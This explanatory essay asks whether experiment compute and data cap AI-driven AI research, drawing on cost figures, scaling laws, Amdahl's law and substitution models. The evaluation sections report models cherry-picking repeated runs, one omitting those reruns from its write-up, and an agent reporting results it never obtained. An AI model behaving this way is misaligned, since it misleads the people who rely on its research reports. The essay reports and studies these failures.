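# Do the costs of data and experiments limit AI progress, and how do they compare with the limits on human research?

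## What it means for learning to be limited by data and experiments

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) is largely experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better model, writes the code, trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. AI systems now do much of the thinking and coding in this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May 2026. According to a later Anthropic figure cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI did 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising it only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Such systems can think faster than people, and a company can run many copies at once. If they come to do research much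 faster than people, what will they still have to wait for?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. By this rough calculation, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if a system as good as a human expert costs no more to run than today's models. But that would not by itself provide the computing power to test all their ideas, or the results of measurements nobody has made yet.

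### Two kinds of learning

"Learning" means two things in this debate, and people often confuse them. A model learns skills from training data. Engineers feed it text, or have it practise on tasks with automatic scoring, and its internal numbers change until it can fix a bug or draft a contract. A field or a company learns by experiment which methods work, for instance whether a design that works best in a small model still works best in a large one. Similarly, medical students learn from textbooks what the profession found out by running trials, and reading the textbooks faster does not replace the trials needed to find out more.

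*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates data from experiments in its model of AI progress. Computing power for experiments goes into finding better methods, while data goes into producing an AI system's capabilities. When a company can't run enough experiments, its researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell which are good. If it lacks data, it may know how to train a system and still get one that is poor at some skill, because nobody has recorded what that skill consists of.

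Each kind of learning can help or hold up the other, and much of the disagreement comes from this. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI research requires skills that a model has to learn from data, such as designing experiments, judging which ones are worth running, and operating very large computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is unwritten or depends on studies that nobody has done. On this view, a shortage of data delays the development of automated researchers. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects automated researchers to ease the shortage by soon discovering learning methods that need far less data (methods with better sample efficiency).

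Whether data limits AI progress depends mainly on how much real-world data a model needs before its skills carry over to new areas. The program AlphaZero needed none to master chess. It took only four hours of training, because the rules of chess let a computer score every game it plays against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar process of self-play, but in a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited by Transformer, the process took decades because safety and practical considerations slowed each round of learning.

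### What research uses up besides thought

Trial runs use computing power. To test the same idea at the same scale, a team of people and a team of AI systems need the same chips for the same number of hours, but the AI team also needs chips to run the AI systems themselves.

People's training data is mostly experience. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. But every teenager has to put in those hours, whereas once a model learns a skill, every copy of it has that skill.

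Physical experiments can only go as fast as their materials allow. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that cell cultures have to grow, mouse colonies take many months to breed to the right genotype, and work on people and animals needs approval. An AI system that reads the literature in a minute still has to wait as long for the mice as a researcher who takes a year to read it.

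Research also has to wait when steps must be done in sequence, even where nothing biological is involved. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Adding more engineers won't let them double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Such waits hold back fast thinkers more than slow ones, since a system that thinks fifty times faster than a person could do about twelve years of human thinking during a three-month training run.

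Moving knowledge between workers also takes time and effort. People need years of education, and more time to settle into a new group, but copies of an AI system can start with identical weights (the numbers set during training) and read the same experiment logs. The copies still have to divide up the work because, as Trammell points out, a million researchers are useful only insofar as they don't all pursue the same plan.

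### The terms of the dispute

*Research labour* is the thinking, coding and planning that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used for trial runs to find out what works, as distinct from training the final model that customers use. AI research labour also runs on chips, so "compute" can refer to either use, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "compute" means only the chips that run the automated researchers. The paper notes that experiment compute could also be a bottleneck but leaves it out of the model.

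*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, and it rises as methods improve. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues mention, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of this progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms, and that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that help mainly in large models. So the usual measure of what a company has learned by experiment may partly reflect its spending on data and chips.

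Two inputs are *complements* if a shortage of one makes more of the other nearly useless, and *substitutes* if one can replace the other. Pilots and aeroplanes are complements, since an airline with ten planes has no use for a thousandth pilot. Economists measure how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, say it is not at all obvious whether research labour and experiment compute are complements. If they are, a surge of AI labour achieves little more once the computing power for research runs short. But labour can replace some experiments if it goes into designing them more carefully or picking better ones to run.

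Whether research labour can replace chips matters most in a *software intelligence explosion*, the subject of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The term means accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving its own methods, with little or no growth in hardware. In that scenario, research labour multiplies while the stock of chips barely grows.

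### Slowing progress, ending its acceleration, capping it

The claim that experiments or data will limit such an explosion can mean three things. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose that without any such limit, successive doublings of AI capability would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on.

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
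| No limit | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Progress slows by a factor of two | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Acceleration stops at 3 months | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability reaches a cap after three doublings | 12 | 6 | 3 | never | never |

A fixed slowdown delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If acceleration ends, growth continues at a steady rate, which may be very fast. A cap stops growth altogether. Over any period that people are likely to plan for, a fixed slowdown can hold back progress more than an end to acceleration would. In the example, the slowed path takes almost four years to complete five doublings, while the path that stops accelerating takes 27 months. The slowed path pulls ahead only at the twelfth doubling, when capability has grown about 4,000-fold.

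Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, suggests that the generation time could put an end to acceleration. This is the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI improves AI. It ranges from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, through months, for better ways of training one, to decades, for a new technology for making chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can shrink towards zero. If they stop shrinking, and each trip around the loop multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential at a constant rate. Chan and colleagues note that training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more, but even with a fixed three-month wait, progress would still accelerate if each new model improved on the last by a larger factor than its predecessor did.

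Acceleration can also fail because ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce can compensate for, progress fades even without a minimum waiting time or a limit on capability.

Ord lists training data among the things that can cap an intelligence explosion. The data that exists, or that a company could gather during an explosion, may contain little information about many domains, so a very intelligent system could still have no way to acquire certain skills. An explosion may also run into more than one kind of limit. Ord describes a possible course in which growth speeds up while machines replace people in the loop, continues at a constant high rate once the loop can get no shorter, and then levels off near some ceiling.

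### A serial limit: Amdahl's law

The simplest model of a limit on speed comes from computer design. Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, concerns programs of which only a part can be split among many processors. The part that has to run in sequence sets, in the words of *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a "hard upper bound" on the gain. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to science. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $S$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

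$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/S},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $S$ becomes.

If a ten-day research cycle consists of six days of thinking and coding and four days of waiting for trial runs to finish, $f$ is 0.6.

| Speed of thinking and coding | Days of thinking and coding | Days of waiting | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | 4 | 10 days | 1 |
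| 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 days | 2.17 |
| 100 times faster | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 days | 2.46 |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 4 | 4 days | 2.5 |

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments to run. Thinking ten times faster makes the cycle about 2.2 times faster, and even instantaneous thought would make it only 2.5 times faster, raising the number of cycles a year from 36 to 91. With tenfold faster thinking, waiting takes up 87% of the cycle, up from 40%, so further gains depend almost entirely on shortening the runs. At that point, cutting the wait from four days to three would help more than making thought instantaneous.

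Anthropic reports a similar problem in its own work, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company now also has another copy of Claude review proposed changes before they go in. The slow part of a process is therefore not always fixed, although the formula treats it as fixed. Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold, which would make the speed-up larger.

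In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) says that how far AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The ten-day example gives numbers for the share and the productivity, and assumes the strongest possible bottleneck, where no amount of thought can replace an hour of waiting.

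That is too strict, because better thinking can also lead to fewer or shorter runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists some ways to do this, such as working at smaller scale, designing each experiment better, and stopping it early once the answer is clear. If such choices halve the waiting in the example, the cycle with tenfold thinking drops from 4.6 days to 2.6, and the speed-up rises to 3.8, above the supposed maximum of 2.5. Better ideas would also reduce the number of cycles a discovery takes. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a contribution to an online debate about AI forecasts, accepts that excellent choices of experiment can make up for some slowness elsewhere, but argues that the slowest step can still set the overall pace.

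The example also assumes that the researcher sits idle during the four-day wait, which few researchers do. Someone who starts a second project in that time gets more done per month, and AI systems could run hundreds of projects at once with enough chips. So the 2.5-fold maximum applies to a single line of inquiry, in which each run depends on the result of the last. More chips allow more lines of inquiry in parallel, as Trammell observes, but shortening any one of them requires something like faster chips.

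Other omissions make the AI's progress look easier than it would be. The sceptic Forethought sets out to answer expects the easy discoveries to come first, so that later ones need more experiments and take more than four days. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, the interviewees were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, because some new algorithms work only at large scale. A small trial would wrongly suggest that such an algorithm fails, so researchers would have to run the large experiment or miss the discovery.

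## What AI experiments cost and how large they must be

AI companies usually test a new idea on a small model first, where a failure costs little, and pay for larger tests only if the results look good. The cost of progress therefore depends on how large the tests have to get before researchers can trust the results.

### From an idea to a finished model

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. The table follows a new one through an imaginary company. The staff times and trial sizes are hypothetical, but the computing price, $2 an hour for one Nvidia H100 chip, is the going rate given in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending. The final run is about the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

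| Step | Staff time | Training runs | Cost of chips | Wait for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 week | none | none | none |
| Code | 2 weeks | brief checks | negligible | hours |
| Small runs | 1 week | 20 runs on 8 chips each | $7,700 | 1 day |
| Larger runs | 1 week | 2 runs on 64 chips each | $18,000 | 3 days |
| Larger still | 2 weeks | 2 runs on 512 chips each | $250,000 | 5 days |
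| Largest trial | 4 weeks | 2 runs on 4,096 chips each | $3.9 million | 10 days |
| Final model | many teams | 1 run on 60,000 chips | $350 million | 120 days |

Testing the new optimiser takes twenty small runs because researchers have to try it at several settings to judge it fairly, and repeat runs from different random starting points. Two runs of the same method rarely end with the same score, so a gain smaller than the usual difference between them may be luck.

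At this stage, the company has spent more on researchers than on computing. If a week of a researcher's time costs $10,000, it has spent $40,000 on pay and less than $8,000 on computing. AI researchers interviewed by Forethought also said that coding time usually limits small experiments, and that faster coding would therefore let a company run many more of them.

By contrast, the two runs on 4,096 chips cost about 100 times as much as the four weeks of staff time that go with them. Better code saves little on runs this large, because researchers remove most bugs at small scale. The runs also have to be done in order, since nobody wants to pay for the 4,096-chip test until the 512-chip test has gone well. Even if thinking and coding were instant, the company would wait 19 days for its trial runs.

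An optimiser that passes then has to wait for the company's next big model and work alongside every other change planned for that model. Companies check this beforehand with "derisking runs", but some risk remains. The final run in the example is 176 times as large as the largest trial, and an optimiser that fails only at that size could waste $350 million and four months.

Most ideas never get this far. Suppose the company tries 100 ideas on 8 chips, 20 of them on 64, five on 512 and one on 4,096. It spends $4.3 million on pay, over 90% of it before any idea leaves the 8-chip stage, and $6.3 million on chips, over 60% of it on the last two runs. If AI systems did all the staff's work for free, the company would save the $4.3 million and could try many more ideas. But if it tried ten times as many, and one in a hundred still deserved the 4,096-chip test, it would also need ten times as many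 of those tests.

### Where the computing goes

Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of models it released.

The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research costs over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which puts research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. Final runs would take about 12% of the total if the period were one year and about 8% if it were three, so this assumption matters little. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5 alone, multiplying the low ends of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and price gives $130 million, and multiplying the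 high ends gives $1.2 billion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Each had spent less than 5% as much as OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that training the released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. Cunningham and colleagues report that Morrison and colleagues (2026) found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

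Denain and Wu point out that the other 80% or 90% goes not only to experiments but also to generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. Cunningham and colleagues, however, describe all of it as going to experiments in OpenAI's case. A growing part goes to running AI systems that write code. Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

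The shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Research does fewer calculations per chip than a final run, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If research chips did half as many calculations per dollar as chips used for final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of OpenAI's calculations, compared with 10% of its spending.

Even so, the budgets limit *frontier-scale experiments*, trial runs close in size to the largest models of their time. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in 2024, and the remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for only nine repeats of them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though that sum includes serving customers. A larger budget won't pay for more full-size tests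 if spending on final runs grows in proportion, because each test will then cost more too.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. As a company's stock of chips grows, it can run many more experiments if their size can stay fixed, but hardly any more if they must be nearly as large as its full training runs.

Companies behind the frontier can avoid some of this cost by reading what the leaders publish, training on the output of the leaders' models, or concentrating on what the leaders have shown to be possible. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies would therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

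None of these figures include pay. Epoch AI has compared staff costs with research computing at three companies:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff | up to $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
| Staff as a share of the two | up to 41% | 25% | 28% |

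Anthropic's staff figure is an upper limit because it includes other expenses, and the staff costs of all three companies include people who aren't researchers. So at MiniMax and Z.ai, researchers' pay is probably a quarter or less of what each company spends on researchers and their computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. A typical university laboratory spends more on pay than on equipment and materials.

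These shares give a rough idea of what more staff or more chips would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, adding 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. If pay is a quarter of the budget and chips are the rest, 10% more staff would add about 2.5% to research effort, and 10% more chips about 7.5%. The rule works only for small changes. If AI makes research labour a thousand times more plentiful, the effect depends on how easily labour can replace chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

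### Why small tests can mislead

Researchers seldom judge an idea from one size of model. They train several sizes, plot the results and extend the line to the size they plan to build. They can do this because *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. A simple version of such a *scaling law* is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b},$$

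where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the method. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues still treat as the basic model, also takes account of the amount of data.

In the optimiser example, let compute be 1 for the smallest run. Say the old optimiser has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.05$, while the new one has $a = 1.05$ and $b = 0.065$, with the same $E$ for both. The new optimiser starts out worse but gains more from size. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old optimiser would need to match the new one, as a multiple of what the new one uses:

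$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b_{\text{old}}} C_{\text{new}}^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{old}}-1} \approx 0.38\, C_{\text{new}}^{\,0.3}.$$

| Size of run with the new optimiser | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the old optimiser needs to match it, as a multiple | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

The old optimiser wins at sizes 1 and 10, but the multiple doubles with that tenfold increase in size. If that trend continues, the new optimiser will pull ahead at about 26 times the smallest run. The trend across small runs can therefore show which method is better at larger sizes, even when a researcher who looked only at the winner of each run would drop that method.

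A small error in measuring $b$ can change the prediction a lot. If the researcher measured $b$ for the new optimiser as 0.060 instead of 0.065, the predicted gain at the largest size would be 2.4 times rather than 6 times. Chance can easily cause an error of this size when the runs are small and few, which is one reason companies pay for larger ones.

Real methods also seem to behave this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining has improved by 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times and 98 times, so a group that could afford only small models would have seen less than a tenth of the efficiency gain at the frontier.

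The gap matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips barely grows. Between sizes 1,000 and 10,000 in the table, the optimiser's advantage doubles only because the company trained a bigger model, without any new idea. If part of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency arose this way, that source of gains would end once training runs stopped growing, and researchers would need to find better methods faster to maintain the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues count the past dependence of algorithmic progress on growing compute as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as staff and chips stop growing.

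Some methods may show no benefit in small models even if they work in larger ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. One of Forethought's interviewees thought it might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, extrapolating from results with the small models would not have predicted its success. Researchers can look for the smallest model that gives an informative result, but with a new kind of method they may not know how large that model must be until they have trained it.

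### Can many small runs replace a few large ones?

Forethought put this question to five current and former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, giving the company 900 times as much research labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The middle columns of the table give the interviewees' guesses about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go.

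| Interviewee | Running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible | Designing experiments better | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 15% faster | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 years |
| 2 | a bigger gain than fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | a smaller gain than fixing all bugs | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 10 times | 2 to 4 times | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | "massively" faster | 2 to 5 times | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 years |
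| 5 | 15–20% faster | 10–15% faster | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 years |

Even the most optimistic of them expected 900 times the labour to produce only 20 times the progress. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips, so more thinking would not speed things up enormously.

Their guesses about smaller experiments range from 5% to tenfold, even though they had done this work themselves. The optimistic case is that AI researchers would know much better than human researchers which results carry over to large models, because they could compare every run the company had ever done, while a person remembers a few dozen. The pessimistic case is that competent researchers already choose the scale of their experiments well, and that some questions can't be answered with small experiments.

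Interviewee 5 expected little from any single improvement but still thought that ten years of progress would happen in one or two, so some of the gain would have to come from elsewhere. The interviews include a few possible sources. One researcher expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another pointed to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, which uses so little compute that a shortage of skilled people limits it more than a shortage of chips.

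The interviewees were five people from the interviewers' own networks, a small and probably unrepresentative sample. In early 2024, none of them had worked with AI systems that could carry out research projects. The reasons they gave are more useful than the averages of their answers.

### Choosing what to test

A company that can't replace its large experiments can waste fewer of them if its researchers have good *research taste*, the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing and when to give up on one. Suppose the company has 100 ideas, five of which would work, and enough chips to test ten. If it picks at random, on average it will find one that works in every two rounds of testing. A researcher whose ten favourites include two of the good ideas finds four times as many with the same chips. To match that by picking at random, the company would need four times the computing.

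Forethought's interviewees also disagreed about whether taste in choosing experiments can improve much beyond that of good researchers. One thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better choices would help a lot. Another said that many people already choose very well, and that noise in experimental results limits how much better anyone could get.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that AI systems will acquire this skill simply by getting better at coding. Lambert describes research as poking around in data, building intuitions and launching big runs on a hunch. While developing the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of made-up instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. On this view, AI systems that learn by maximizing a score will be good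 at raising a known score but poor at noticing unexpected effects like this one.

Since then, several groups have tested the taste of AI systems directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test closest to an AI company's work, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Owen and Bye asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (equal to one chip running for 3,000 hours) and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method. They then compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

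Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models used part of their computing to make their results look better than they were, by repeating nearly identical runs and reporting the best. This exploits the random variation that careful researchers repeat runs to rule out. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A company that relied on such reports could send a useless method on to tests costing millions, so people would have to check everything first.

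A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. Owen and Bye also tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, though still below the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments, which was a failure of judgement because the method works. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

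InnovationEval has so far covered only one invention, and 3,000 GPU-hours is less than a single 64-chip run in the optimiser example. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar weaknesses in a trial with a different design. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors rejected both attempts. R&D World reports that the agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but struggled to decide which hypothesis justified using a week of compute and to recognise when an approach had failed.

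In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried using more computing. Their system, ResearchArena, has AI agents do a whole research project, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117 papers that cost about $9 each. When reviewers saw only the text, Claude Code's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Scores dropped when reviewers could also see the code and the logs, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers would get into a top conference.

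Weak experiments were the main reason. Half of the papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset, one random starting point, or one size of model where the question called for several. The agents failed in different ways:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Total time per paper | 13.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
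| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that don't match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments, took the least time, and often reported results it had never obtained. Codex reported its results honestly but cautiously, often presenting its work as a pilot study.

Zhang and colleagues then had Codex repeat the eight areas that need graphics chips on much faster hardware. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the bottleneck was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute. This is convincing for Codex, because it planned fewer than six experiments and called the result a pilot study, so it had little use for faster chips.

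But they reran only Codex, the most cautious planner of the three agents, and the paper gives the new hardware as one H100 chip in one place and eight in another, so it is hard to tell how much extra computing Codex had. More importantly, the result concerns an agent that had too few good experiments to keep its chips busy. Forethought's interviewee with the backlog was in the opposite position. Better taste would move agents like Codex towards that position, because an agent that designs experiments well soon has more worth running than its chips can handle.

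## Whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments

Suppose a company that is already using all its chips gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. Its research will speed up by some factor between one and a thousand. Both sides in the dispute over a software intelligence explosion estimate that factor with the same formula from economics.

### A cap on speed

Let $E$ be experiment compute and $L$ research labour, each scaled so that today's amount is 1. The *constant elasticity of substitution* formula gives the pace of research as

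$$F = \left[\alpha E^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Today's pace is also 1. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much experiments matter at the starting point. The number $\rho$ is the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ in another form. It is negative when labour and experiments are complements and positive when they are substitutes.

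If $E$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows, and $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero. At $\rho = -0.4$, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour takes it from 1 to 0.06. The labour term drops out of the bracket, and $F$ approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho}$, which no amount of labour can exceed. When $\rho$ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $F = E^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, which has no cap. The table gives the pace of research for $\alpha = 0.5$.

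| Research labour | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ ($\sigma = 1$) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
| $\rho = -0.2$ ($\sigma = 0.83$) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| $\rho = -0.4$ ($\sigma = 0.71$) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

This cap limits how fast AI can improve, not how capable it can become. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, it would triple every 11 days with research at 32 times today's pace, and every nine weeks at 5.7 times. In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, with no new hardware. That is about ten and a half triplings, so research would have to average 10.5 times its present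 pace, which is possible under a cap of 32 but not under a cap of 5.7.

Davidson treats $\alpha$ as the less important number and sets it at 0.5, but the caps are very sensitive to it. They fall from 32 and 5.7 to 7.6 and 2.8 at $\alpha = 2/3$, and to 4.2 and 2.1 at $\alpha = 3/4$. If a company divides its research budget well, $\alpha$ is the share it spends on experiments. About three quarters of what MiniMax and Z.ai spend on staff and research computing goes to computing, though not all of that computing is for experiments, and companies may misjudge what they need. Davidson chose 0.5 because companies plainly want both more top researchers and more chips. That is a good argument against an $\alpha$ near 0 or 1, but it gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.75.

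### A number borrowed from factories

The case for a low cap comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far labour could replace them. Epoch had no good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that $\sigma$ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to $\rho$ of about $-0.4$. Epoch argued that with a value that low, a software explosion would stall before improving efficiency tenfold.

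Epoch also pointed out that software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion. It called its evidence low-quality and concluded only that such an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

Davidson replied with a long list of objections. The best statistical one is that the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two in studies of manufacturing, but would change by a factor of thousands or millions in an intelligence explosion. In the table, the speed-ups for the three values of $\rho$ are the same to one decimal place when labour doubles, but differ more than sixfold when it increases a thousandfold. We therefore can't learn much from factory data about the right-hand side of the table, even if the formula holds there, which nobody has tested.

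Estimates of $\sigma$ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms with plenty of labour at first have too few machines for it, but later invent ways of working that suit the new balance of labour and machines. AI researchers might reorganise like this in weeks. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a factory that reorganises usually buys different machines, whereas the AI researchers would still have the same chips.

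Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers but not the effect of having better ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, rather than the median. The median guess was six times faster. Such a large gain from differences among people suggests that much more capable AI systems could speed up progress more than the formula predicts for extra copies of today's staff.

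One of the two further arguments Davidson puts most weight on is that the caps are too low to believe. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up AI software progress even tenfold, given everything they could do with small experiments, early stopping and better ideas. But when Forethought itself interviewed five AI researchers, three guessed that 900 times as much research labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 2 to 3.3. The formula gives higher speed-ups of 30 at $\rho = 0$, 10 at $\rho = -0.2$ and 4.8 at $\rho = -0.4$. The interviewees were picturing fast copies of existing employees, not superintelligences, and some were thinking more about how long experiments take than about the number of chips. Their guesses therefore don't refute Davidson, but they make a low cap harder to dismiss.

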